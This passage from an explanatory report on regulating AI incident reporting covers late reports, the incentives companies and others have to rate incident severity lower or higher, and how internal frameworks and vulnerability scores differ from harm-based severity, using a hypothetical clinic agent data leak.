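Late reports make these comparisons harder. According to BMJ Group, an analysis of recent FDA data found that more than 400,000 medical device reports arrived more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. If companies reported AI incidents that late, a regulator couldn't rely on the latest year's incident count, let alone the severity of those incidents.

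### Reasons to choose a lower category

Reporters may also benefit from choosing a particular category. If a rating of 4 triggers an investigation and a 3 doesn't, a company that can't decide between them has a reason to choose 3. It can do this without lying, for example by describing a patient's injury as temporary before anyone knows whether the patient will recover, or by rating a leak by the records that thieves have used instead of all the records they took.

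Other reporters have reasons to exaggerate. Van Dael and colleagues point out that hospital staff may want to avoid blame, while patients may want redress. In the clinic case, an insurer hoping to recover its $300,000 from the developer would benefit from a higher rating. A cautious company might also choose a higher category than necessary if the penalty for under-reporting were large.

Training doesn't remove these incentives, since somebody who understands the boundary between two categories is also better able to keep an incident on the side they prefer. Having officials choose the category helps more, but companies would still decide which facts to include in their reports. Numerical thresholds are easier to check, but they give companies a reason to undercount. If the threshold were 100,000 records, an unusually large number of reported leaks of around 95,000 would be a warning sign.

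A company that already grades incidents internally might copy its grade onto the regulator's form. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety and security frameworks of 11 AI developers, including Microsoft, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. About half described a dedicated process for responding to incidents. Microsoft's plan includes crisis managers and forensic investigators, while OpenAI mentions a plan but gives no operational details. The review covered monitoring and response but did not compare severity scales, and the published frameworks may not show everything the companies do.

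Even a well-designed internal scale may measure something other than harm. Security teams, for example, often rate vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses an attacker could exploit. Bieringer and colleagues keep vulnerabilities separate from incidents because one vulnerability can lead to many incidents and one incident can involve several vulnerabilities. They mention a severity score for AI, like the one security teams use for ordinary software, only as a possible later step.

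Suppose the flaw in the clinic's agent could expose the records of every clinic that uses the agent. The developer could reasonably rate the flaw as critical and the one leak so far as moderate. Unless the regulator specifies which rating to report, some companies will enter the severity of the flaw and others the severity of the harm.
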